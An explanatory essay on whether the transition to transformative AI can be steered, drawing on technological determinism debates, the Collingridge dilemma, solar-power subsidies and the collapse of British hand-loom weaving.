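# Whether the transition to transformative AI can be steered, and how much of its disruption is avoidable

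## What it means to steer a technology transition

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, though several of the people building AI expect it within a few years. A technology transition is the period in which a new technology replaces older ways of working and institutions adjust to it. Steering a transition means influencing it on purpose, and this can partly succeed. For example, a government that fails to keep a machine out may still decide who bears the losses it causes. People have long asked how much of the misery of past transitions anyone could have prevented. The AI transition is still at an early stage, so the answer could affect what people do about it.

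AI is constantly compared with industrialisation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the leading AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain) at "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. More than 200 economists and industry leaders had drawn the same parallel the day before, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026). In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis explained that ten times the impact, over a decade instead of a century, is "like a hundred X". That means a hundred times as much change per year, but he gives no unit for the change, so the figure is probably best taken as a vivid way of saying "very large and very fast". He also has a commercial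 interest in people believing it, as PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* (2025) pointed out about an earlier version of the claim.

In the interview behind that article, Hassabis agreed that society should take steps to minimise the disruption. He also said of the Industrial Revolution that "we wouldn't wish it hadn't happened". Both views seem reasonable, but "minimise" could mean several things. Taken literally, it means not having the transition at all, which he rules out. It might mean keeping the worst year as mild as possible, which would be a reason to spread the change over more time. It might mean keeping the total loss from start to finish as small as possible. A slower transition does not always do that, because patients whom a new medicine would have cured in 2032 have to wait until 2042. Or it might matter more who bears the losses than how large they are in total,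 in which case compensation could be enough.

Hassabis came closest to choosing in a podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)*. He said industrialisation took roughly a century and dislocated different parts of the labour force at different times, until people created unions and other new organisations to restore some balance. He suggested that society might work out the dislocations in advance and "mitigate those earlier or more effectively this time". This offers a workable standard, which is to keep the transition but remove whatever harm foresight could have removed. Applying it requires some way of telling which harm that is.

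### Definitions of transformative AI

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) collects four definitions of transformative AI, which differ more than their wording suggests. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) meant advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Baobao Zhang and Dafoe (2019) meant systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz (2018), also a political scientist, used the term for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

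Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its actual effects on the world. Dafoe defines it by the effects it could have, with no historical benchmark for what counts as "radical". Horowitz defines it by what the machine can do and sets an upper limit on that, so his definition would exclude a superintelligence that remade the economy but might include a fairly ordinary chatbot. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

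Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone address this by distinguishing three levels of transformative AI. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning that once it has happened, no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI does too, but the change is extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, and its only precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to this top level, which also fits Hassabis's comparison and is the most useful sense of "transformative AI" for asking about steering.

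Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no agreement that any single technology has ever produced change at the top level. Clusters of technologies, together with other social factors, seem to have produced it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI may be unusual because it is a method that generates a cluster by itself. Even so, anyone hoping to steer the transition may have to steer a dozen technologies with different owners.

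### Development and diffusion

Different people mostly influence a technology's development, meaning how it improves, and its diffusion, meaning how it spreads. Laboratories and their funders set the pace of development, while diffusion depends on employers, hospitals, regulators and customers. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he was astounded by economists who ask where AI shows up in GDP. He was probably thinking about development, while the economists were thinking about diffusion. Technologies with very many uses often raise productivity only after a long run of complementary inventions, which is economists' standard explanation for the gap and one that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also mention.

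AI capabilities are advancing faster than firms are adopting them in late 2026. METR measures the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that an AI model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR has since warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are nearly too easy for the best models. Meanwhile, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August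 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). Evidence on AI doing AI research comes mostly from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), claimed to have an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

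The distinction matters for steering because some harms need no further development, so even a complete halt to new models would not prevent them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of surveillance. In their view, existing AI could permanently change policing and privacy if states used it widely enough, and whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology.

### Five things a society can steer

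Steering a technology transition can mean influencing whether and when the technology arrives, its pace, its direction (which of several possible versions comes first or gets most of the effort), its permitted uses, and how its gains and losses are distributed. Control over one of these gives little control over the others.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether and when a drug may go on sale, but doctors may then generally prescribe it for conditions the agency never assessed. The agency therefore has much more control over a drug's arrival than over its use. Nearly the reverse is true of smartphones. No government chose when they would arrive, but many forbid drivers to hold one while driving, and the police can enforce that reasonably well.

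The British government controlled the pace of the switch to digital television. It turned off the analogue signal region by region between 2007 and 2012, which gave households time to buy a digital set or a converter. The government had a timetable for this diffusion, but no comparable one for how fast manufacturers improved the sets.

Direction can concern a small detail. Since the end of 2024, the European Union has required new phones to charge through a USB-C socket, which determines what version of the phone is sold without affecting how many people own one or what they do with it. Direction can also become hard to change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor patented in 1878. Many people now think the layout is inferior, but so much depends on it that it is very unlikely to be replaced.

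A government can sometimes still influence how a technology's gains and losses are distributed after it has lost its other options for steering the transition. Ride-hailing drivers were working in Sydney before New South Wales legalised the business in 2015. The state had failed to keep them out, but it could still charge a one-dollar levy on each trip and use the money to help holders of taxi licences, which had lost much of their value.

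Hassabis has discussed all five in the case of AI, and his own laboratory shows how loosely they are connected. DeepMind built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, and released its predictions for about 200 million of them for free. By his account, three million researchers in 190 countries use it. DeepMind controlled the distribution of that technology almost entirely. It also has some say over how AI is used. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said that frontier laboratories "have choices" between applying AI to things like medicine and applying it to "exploitative things".

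AI development did not follow the timing or direction he wanted. In the conversation McDowell published, he said that if he could have chosen, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It might have arrived ten years later, but the public would have benefited in the meantime from specialised tools that researchers produced along the way, "like more AlphaFolds". This proposal is clearer than "slow down" because it delays the general system and brings forward the narrow ones. He attributes the different outcome to language being far easier to learn from internet text than he had expected. That made chatbots a commercial product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and a race followed. In the interview that PC Gamer reported, he called fair distribution of the resulting wealth "more of a political question". That is true, but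 it also means that the person with perhaps the most influence over development expects somebody else to handle the losses.

### When a harm counts as avoidable

A harm was avoidable if someone could have foreseen it in time to act, some actor had a workable way to prevent it, and the harm prevented would have outweighed the downsides of preventing it, including any benefits given up. If the action would have prevented only part of the harm, only that part was avoidable.

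Foresight is rarely certain, so R has to be an expected amount. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 100. The expected loss is 10, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it costs 5 but not if it costs 20. Skipping the precaution at 20 is not a mistake, even if the loss then occurs. Hindsight makes many harms look more avoidable than they were. The foresight condition could also fail outright for AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise the possibility that radical change comes without smaller changes beforehand to serve as a warning.

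Road deaths are a convenient trial of the test, because they turn out to be three kinds of harm under one name.

Some deaths follow from the technology itself. Cars moving at speed among people on foot will kill some of them. A limit of ten miles an hour on every road would prevent nearly all of these deaths, but it would also give up most of what people want a car for. By the definition above, the deaths that remain after every worthwhile precaution are unavoidable. Which precautions are worthwhile is a matter of judgement, and towns that argue over a limit of 20 or 30 miles an hour are arguing about C.

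Other deaths happened only because cars spread so quickly. Motorists drove on roads built for horses, and nobody had tested their driving. Britain did not make the driving test compulsory until 1935, decades after the first cars. Slower adoption would have given roads and licensing time to catch up, but faster licensing would also have narrowed the gap. In general, it seems that harms caused by the pace of a technology can be reduced either by slowing the technology or by speeding up the institutions, and the second may require much less sacrifice.

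Other deaths are ones that people merely failed to prevent. Volvo began fitting the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent, but Britain did not require people in front seats to wear a belt until 1983. Over those 24 years, the danger was well known and the remedy was a belt that took a few seconds to fasten. Opponents of compulsion counted the loss of personal liberty as a cost, but one would have to value that liberty very highly for C to exceed R. Most of the deaths that belts would have prevented in that period were avoidable.

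The same sorting applies to work. When a machine makes a craftsman's skill worthless, he loses something however slowly the change comes, as the hand-loom weavers did when power looms took over their trade. But how long he then goes without work depends heavily on pace. Suppose a technology eliminates a million jobs and the economy can find new places for 150,000 people a year. If the losses come at 100,000 a year for ten years, everyone finds a place within the year. If they all come in the first year, 850,000 people are still out of work at the end of it, and the last of them do not find a place until the seventh. Real labour markets are messier, but the example is a reason to take the "ten times faster" in Hassabis's comparison at least as seriously as the "ten times bigger". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a related point about employers, who found new uses for labour after earlier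 waves of automation but might not do so if this wave comes too quickly.

Whether a harm caused by the speed of the transition is avoidable depends on who is acting. Hassabis describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoners' dilemma. Each would prefer that all of them take more care, but any laboratory that takes extra time over safety loses ground to rivals that don't. A single laboratory might change very little by slowing down, so for that laboratory the harm would be close to unavoidable. All of them together, or a government able to bind them all, could perhaps avoid it with a modest sacrifice. Hassabis proposes a US standards body that could coordinate such a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. That body would also have to bring in laboratories from other countries, or the same dilemma would arise between states instead of companies.

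## The argument that societies have only partial control over technology

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. If a strong version were true, most attempts at steering would be wasted. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, published a very strong version in October 2025. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. It argues that people can put up barriers by banning some technologies and hurrying others along, but that this will "only delay the inevitable".

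### The case against steering

The argument is roughly that technologies depend on earlier ones, so nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once the necessary parts exist, somebody soon puts them together. If the result gives its users a large advantage they could not get any other way, they overtake the people who refuse it, and nobody has kept everyone from using such a technology for long. AI that does whole jobs without human help would give its users an enormous advantage. The conclusion is that somebody will build it, and people can choose only whether to help.

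Barnett and colleagues support the claim about invention with cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay's AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power for it existed. Isolated societies also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, although the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

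Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that one inventor can prevent very little, but the essay draws a broader conclusion from it. It provides little evidence about what all the inventors could prevent together, or what a government with power over them could prevent. Suppose ten teams are working on an invention and each has a 20% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If one team gives up on principle, the chance falls only to 87%, but if eight give up, it falls to 36%. Simultaneous discovery also provides no evidence about inventions that nobody made, since those left no patent filings to compare.

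Barnett and colleagues answer the obvious counterexamples by arguing that people gave up little when they rejected those technologies. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams did the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several states built them despite efforts to stop the spread. Human cloning became feasible only about a generation ago and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so they think our not using it so far proves little. They also cite controls that failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the policy collapsed within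 five years.

I would be misleading to treat all of these as failures of the same size.

The essay judges the press controls by whether they stopped Protestantism, which is a high standard for a licensing system. It does not estimate how many years the machinery ban gained for British manufacturers, although delay was much of what they wanted from it.

In the last step of the argument, Barnett and colleagues expect that in nearly every job, AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, for example, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. In the essay, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job, they also say full automation is desirable because it would bring great wealth and medical cures.

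### Which premise each reply attacks

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) disputes nearly all of this argument. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI meant to work for individual users, so he has a commercial interest in the view he defends. He first rejects the claim that discoveries come in a fixed order, arguing that nothing in physics requires people to develop tools for attacking computers before tools for defending them. He adds that people don't always use what they have discovered. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built a nearly straight paved road over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that a person can push a wheelbarrow.

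The wheel does show that a society can know about a technology without using it. It is weaker evidence that a society can go its own way, because people who used wheels arrived in 1519 and took over. Drago anticipates this kind of reply and objects that a theory on which every technology eventually spreads is unfalsifiable. His better objection is that the essay starts by claiming that technologies in general appear once they are possible, but ends by claiming this only for those with quick and overwhelming advantages. Anyone can then save the theory by deciding afterwards that an abandoned technology wasn't very advantageous. To prevent this, the advantage should be judged in advance, by what well-informed people expected at the time. The narrower claim survives this test and still seems to cover AI.

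Drago also thinks the AI industry is a product of steering. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models, rather than keep it secret. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT even though most of its staff doubted the product would succeed. He concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer, which is probably an overestimate. Earlier researchers could not have done much with the same ideas because computing was too expensive, and once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could have tried them. The choices may have brought the date forward by a few years, which would still matter a great deal to anyone preparing for it.

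He disputes the claim that full automation must win, arguing that researchers could build tools that keep people competitive. Talented researchers are scarce, so their refusal to work on something has some influence, and workers threatened with replacement would be eager to buy such tools. Part of his argument is out of date because it relied on how poor autonomous agents were in October 2025, and they have since become much better at long tasks.

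*Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes far more, accepting that people discover technologies instead of choosing them and that automation is inevitable. Its example is the submarine. Cornelius Drebbel built one in 1620, and navies eventually used such vessels in combat, though not for almost two centuries. The essay rejects the step from "we cannot stop this" to "we cannot control what it does to us", because who owns the machines, where they are used and who gains from them are still open.

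The founders of Mechanize seem to need this point for their own argument. In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence within twenty years at about one in three. Mechanize argued in a later post that people would do well anyway, because rich countries already redistribute income on a massive scale. If so, that good outcome depends on governments steering the distribution of the gains well.

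In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, Kulveit disputes the Mechanize essay's mostly unstated assumption that humanity will remain as bad at coordinating as it is now. He argues that a civilisation able to form intentions and act on them could choose its technologies. He thinks the trend is in that direction, but he also describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people making human labour worthless. His objection is therefore only as strong as the chance that coordination improves in time. Kulveit also accuses the founders of rationalising their careers. They may be, but that would not make their premises false.

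Some of the best replies are in the comments under Kulveit's post, and they object to the word "only" in "only delay". One commenter observes that a car doing 60 miles an hour will stop eventually, but the passengers care whether it stops with the brakes or against a wall. Another points out that China kept the method of producing silk from spreading west for several centuries after the Silk Road opened, even though anyone who learned it stood to make a fortune. That delay was valuable to Chinese producers, even if the method was bound to spread eventually.

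### How rivalry selects technologies

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers a more careful version of determinism. He set it out in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and discussed it again in an 80,000 Hours interview published in February 2025. Determinism already had a poor reputation among scholars when he began. Writers of the 1960s to 1980s, such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, had described technology almost as an agent with a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about and found people arguing over designs, such as the bicycle's, rather than any such agent.

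Dafoe separates several claims that are all called "determinism". One is that people can build their political aims into objects, as the planners of the Paris boulevards did by making it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. This is compatible with a great deal of human control, at least by the planners. Another is that large systems can gain momentum, as past investment makes them hard to change. A third is that inventions have unintended consequences, which might leave societies drifting, directed neither by people nor by a law of history. The last is that over very long periods, technology shows regular trends, such as faster transport and stronger materials, that seem not to depend on any particular person.

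He noticed that scholars who study small events tend to become constructivists, while those who study centuries tend to become determinists. Both could be right about what they study. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compares them to scientists studying water. Some explain ripples by the wind and some by thrown stones, and one eccentric reports that the sea rises and falls with the moon. The others would be wrong to dismiss the eccentric because they can't see the moon pulling on their ripples, but the eccentric still needs to explain how the moon moves the sea.

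Dafoe's mechanism is military–economic adaptationism. Each group is free to adopt or ignore a new technology, but a group that adopts it and becomes richer or stronger can outbid or conquer its neighbours. The neighbours then adopt the technology too or lose resources to the first group, and the technology spreads either way. It can spread even if most people dislike it. The process also works without much fighting, because governments and firms try to anticipate what would happen to them if they fell behind. Dafoe compares this anticipation to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes.

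Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, Japan brought gunmaking under central control and let the technology decline. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe tells 80,000 Hours that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms. Historians dispute this, since many guns remained in the country. But Japan had clearly fallen far behind, and its choice to let gunmaking decline lasted only as long as stronger powers left it alone.

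The historian Thomas Hughes describes another case. Britain long preferred small local electricity systems, which suited its tradition of local government, but gave them up for a national grid when they became too expensive. Dafoe places the change around the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the grid, so the pressure looks more economic and less military than he suggests.

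Two cases cannot establish a law of history, and Dafoe admits that few are as clear as Japan's. Milner and Solstad provide some broader support in *Technological Change and the International System*, where they argue that stronger competition among states leads governments to speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. But if war, fear of war, trade and the wish to imitate powerful countries all count as competition, it is hard to think of an adoption that competition doesn't explain. The theory is most useful where it predicts differences, so it is worth working out when it implies that control should be strong.

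### When control should be strong

A country's ability to refuse a technology depends partly on how quickly refusing puts it behind its rivals. Suppose two countries have equal economies and one refuses a technology that adds half a percentage point to annual growth. The other's economy would take about 140 years to become twice as large. If the technology added ten percentage points, it would take about seven. A government could tolerate the slower divergence for several generations and might never notice it, but it would have to face the faster one within a couple of elections. Refusing also does less economic harm if a country can change its mind and catch up, as Japan did within a few decades.

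Isolation lets a society go longer without a technology, which is probably why an island could neglect firearms for so long. Substitutes help too, because a country that forgoes one way of generating electricity can use another. Restraint is also easier when there are few rivals and each can see what the others are doing, since a country that trusts the rest to hold back can hold back without falling behind. Rivalry between the United States and China over AI is worrying partly because either country is large enough to undo the other's restraint.

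If Dafoe is right about the mechanism, societies should have the least control over whether a decisive technology arrives and the most over who bears the losses. Renouncing a powerful technology gives rivals an advantage, but banning one use of it may not. A country that forbids its police to identify faces in a crowd, for example, has not weakened its army. Compensating displaced workers is easier still, because a government can tax the owners of new machines to pay for it and still keep the machines. It might lose some investment to countries with lower taxes, but this is a much looser constraint than the one on renouncing a technology.

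Even if that prediction about what rivalry permits is right, governments may not use the freedom. They often fail to compensate people when no foreign power is stopping them.

### Limits that would remain without rivals

Even a world government would have trouble timing its interventions. *The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early ignorance to designs that keep changing and to the many effects that appear only when people use a technology on a large scale.

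Refrigerants illustrate this partial control. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because the existing refrigerants were poisonous or flammable, and the new ones seemed safe. No reasonable regulator would have banned them then. By the time Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, the chemicals were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. Governments still agreed to restrict them in 1987 and have since eliminated nearly all production, helped by the arrival of substitutes. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes Collingridge as calling late control "extremely difficult". That seems about right, though the refrigerant case shows that late control is possible.

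Hughes's idea of technological momentum explains why an established technology is so hard to change. Factories, suppliers, trained engineers and laws build up around it, and the people involved want to keep using what they have. Hughes traced this in the German chemical industry. By the end of the First World War, BASF had plants and specialists for making nitrogen compounds under high pressure. It looked for other uses for them and, with the firms it later merged with, ended up making petrol from coal. When oil turned out to be cheap, the business needed state protection, which the Nazi government supplied. The company had moved into synthetic petrol because it had already invested in the equipment and staff, not because a rival forced it to.

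Hughes argues that technological systems are fairly open to social influence when young and shape society more as they mature. Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate this kind of lock-in. He told 80,000 Hours that the winning technology was often just better, and would probably have won even if somebody had invested heavily in the alternative. American suburbs built around the car are a fairly convincing case of momentum, but the failure of early electric cars is a weaker one because their batteries were poor.

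Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct, and to keep alternatives available, rather than rely on predicting harm. A decision is corrigible in his sense if its makers could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake would do little damage before they fixed it. A utility that builds ten small power stations one after another can change the design after the third, while one that spends fifteen years on a single huge station finds out only at the end whether it was a good idea. Scholars still return to this advice. For example, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, examines what his work offers to current debates about accountability in innovation.

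The same reasoning applies to how a company releases an AI model. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it after discovering a problem. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and no one can recall them all. This is a reason to release models in stages, though publishing weights also has benefits.

But keeping choices reversible costs money. A hospital that adopts software to read its scans might keep enough radiologists to go back to the old system, and pay them every year that the software works. A competing hospital could dismiss its radiologists and charge less, so competition again discourages the caution that Collingridge recommends. His method also fails when a mistake is catastrophic the first time it happens.

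### Why the order of arrival matters

Mechanize may be right about which technologies humanity will eventually develop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a similar idea, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This bold claim covers capabilities, such as cheap power without coal, but not when they will arrive or which machines will provide them. The Mechanize essay goes further, saying that the same technologies will come in roughly the same order and the same way.

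Bostrom himself is a prominent advocate of steering. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from natural risks or from other technologies. This principle is compatible with the completion conjecture. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and the defence against it in 2045, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of disaster. The total chance over the five years is almost 10%. If funders bring the defence forward by three years and regulators delay the danger by two, the two arrive together and the chance falls to about zero. The same technologies exist by 2045 in both cases, and the completion conjecture holds either way.

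Dafoe gives 80,000 Hours three kinds of examples. The first is a safety device for the dangerous technology itself, such as the seat belt, which he points out people could have invented before the car. The second is a defence against the technology's effects, such as a vaccine developed before an outbreak. The third is a less harmful substitute. He describes AI safety research as a whole as an attempt of this kind, since it puts more effort into safety than the market would by itself.

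He is nonetheless rather pessimistic about redirecting technology. Someone who wants to do it has to find two paths that would both work, when finding even the next workable step is so hard that companies pay large sums for it. If the better path is profitable, others are probably on it already and the extra effort changes little. Choosing between the paths also requires predicting what each will lead to, including later inventions that grow out of it, and people are bad at this. Delay also postpones benefits, and economists have built models of the best speed of adoption that weigh this loss against the gains from waiting.

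These doubts apply much less to some projects than to others. Predicting that a vaccine will be useful against the disease it prevents takes far less foresight than predicting that one kind of AI will make society more democratic over fifty years. The most persuasive cases are probably those where the benefit follows from a plain physical fact about the technology.

### Solar power

Solar power is such a case. A panel gives off no carbon dioxide while it runs, and this was as obvious in 1975 as it is today, but panels were then too expensive for most uses. Although Bell Labs had demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, a solar module in the mid-1970s still cost about $100 per watt in today's money, so modules were used for little besides satellites and remote equipment. By 2019 the price had fallen by more than 99%, to below 40 cents per watt, and it has dropped further since.

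The price of solar panels has tended to fall by about 20% each time the world's total installed capacity doubles. Manufacturers learn from experience, build larger factories and spend more on research as the market grows. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%. But when few people buy panels, they stay expensive, which discourages people from buying more. A subsidy can break this circle by paying for the early doublings, which are small. Going from one gigawatt to two takes one more gigawatt, while doubling today's capacity would take more than two thousand.

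Several governments supported the growth of solar power. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. From 2000, a German law required grid companies to buy solar electricity for twenty years at a fixed price, initially about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price. German customers covered the cost through their bills. World solar capacity grew from a little over one gigawatt in 2000 to about 40 in 2010, roughly five doublings, and by then Germany had over two-fifths of it. Chinese manufacturers, with support from their own government, built enormous factories to serve this market.

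*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates how much of the fall in the cost of solar modules was due to policy. It breaks the cost down by factors such as the amount of silicon and the efficiency of the cells, and calculates what each contributed to the decline between 1980 and 2012. It then traces the changes in those factors to research, larger factories and experience. Policies that enlarged the market accounted for about 60% of the decline, mostly by encouraging private research and larger factories. Publicly funded research accounted for a further share.

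This is strong evidence that governments affected the price, but it doesn't show when solar power would have become cheap without them. Some other government might have subsidised it later, or niche markets might have grown slowly until ordinary customers were interested. The delay could have been several years or a few decades. Drago, who considers renewable energy the best example of steering, also overstates how far it has spread when he says that renewables provide close to half of all electricity. They make up nearly half of the world's generating capacity but produce only about a third of its electricity, because the sun doesn't always shine.

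Solar power refutes the claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone does, unless "roughly" allows for very long shifts in timing. It is weaker evidence against the claim about decisive advantages, because Germany risked only money by subsidising panels, and no foreign power could exploit the decision. The policy succeeded by making the cleaner technology cheaper, after which rivalry helped to spread it. The case is therefore more encouraging for people trying to build a better kind of AI than for people trying to persuade everyone to forgo a powerful kind.

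### The partial-control thesis

The partial-control thesis applies to technologies that are feasible, have no close substitute and give their users a large, quick advantage. "Large and quick" needs a definition fixed in advance. An advantage could count as large and quick if well-informed people at the time expect the technology either to let its users coerce those without it, or to make their economy twice the size of an initially equal rival's within 25 years. Such a lead requires a little under three percentage points of extra growth a year.

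The first part of the thesis is that no country or company can prevent such a technology from arriving by abstaining alone. A group can prevent it only while its members include every serious rival and can detect cheating. The second part is that deliberate action can still shift the arrival by years, sometimes decades, and can change which version comes first, what people are allowed to do with it and who bears the losses. People have less of this control the more a choice would set them back against rivals, and the longer they wait to make it.

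A determinist could refute the thesis by comparing places that had access to the same knowledge and materials but had very different policies. If those places ended up with the same technologies at nearly the same time, used them in the same ways and left the same people to bear the losses, the policies made no difference. A single failed ban would not be enough, because the thesis implies that many bans will fail.

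Evidence of much greater control would be a society that gave up a technology of this kind for several generations while its rivals used it, and still kept both its wealth and its independence. Tokugawa Japan might have qualified if Perry had not arrived. An agreement among rivals would also count if it lasted for generations with no means of detecting cheating. Scientists' moratoria in genetics might count too, but only if the research they gave up promised an advantage on this scale. The absence of a technology is not evidence of restraint if it would not have worked or hardly anyone wanted it.

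## Power looms and the British hand-loom weavers, 1780 to 1850

In the early nineteenth century, about one in ten British men wove cotton cloth by hand. By 1850 power looms made almost all of it, and the remaining hand weavers were among the poorest workers in the country. Parliament repeatedly debated their distress at the time, so it is fairly clear what the weavers asked for, what politicians expected and why they refused to act.

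### How the trade grew and collapsed

Spinners turn fibre into yarn, and weavers turn yarn into cloth. Inventors mechanised spinning first, and from the 1780s the new mills produced so much cheap yarn that there were too few weavers to use it. Manufacturers hired more weavers, supplied them with yarn to weave in their own cottages, and paid them by the piece. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates how many people did this work and how quickly power looms, driven by steam engines in factories, took it over.

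| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | 37,000 | – |
| 1792 | – | 95,000 | – |
| 1806 | 0% | 184,000 | hundreds |
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 43,000 | 250,000 |

Weavers' pay rose with demand. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70% as much as a building labourer. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average about a third more than building labourers, which was 93% more than they would have earned at the 1770 ratio. Allen concludes that they earned "double or triple" a labourer's pay, but his averages support that only for the best years or in comparison with farm labourers. His cloth prices imply that a good weaver working full time earned roughly 20 shillings a week.

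Hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars. One weaver told a parliamentary committee that he had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 but 5s 6d in 1834, when he worked two more hours a day. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP John Maxwell told the Commons that the man's wages had once bought 281 pounds of flour but by then bought only 81. Maxwell chose this witness to support his case, but Allen also finds that weavers' earnings fell to bare subsistence. By mid-century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand-loom weaver.

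Allen argues that the hand weavers' high pay helped to bring about the power loom, which then ruined them. William Horrocks patented a power loom in 1802 that averaged about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, whom they paid less than hand weavers earned. A machine for preparing the yarn, invented in 1803, also let one woman with an assistant run two looms. In Allen's cost model, this combination paid for itself at 33 passes a minute when hand weavers' wages were high. If hand weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, the loom would have had to run at about 70 passes a minute, a speed power looms did not reach until around 1820.

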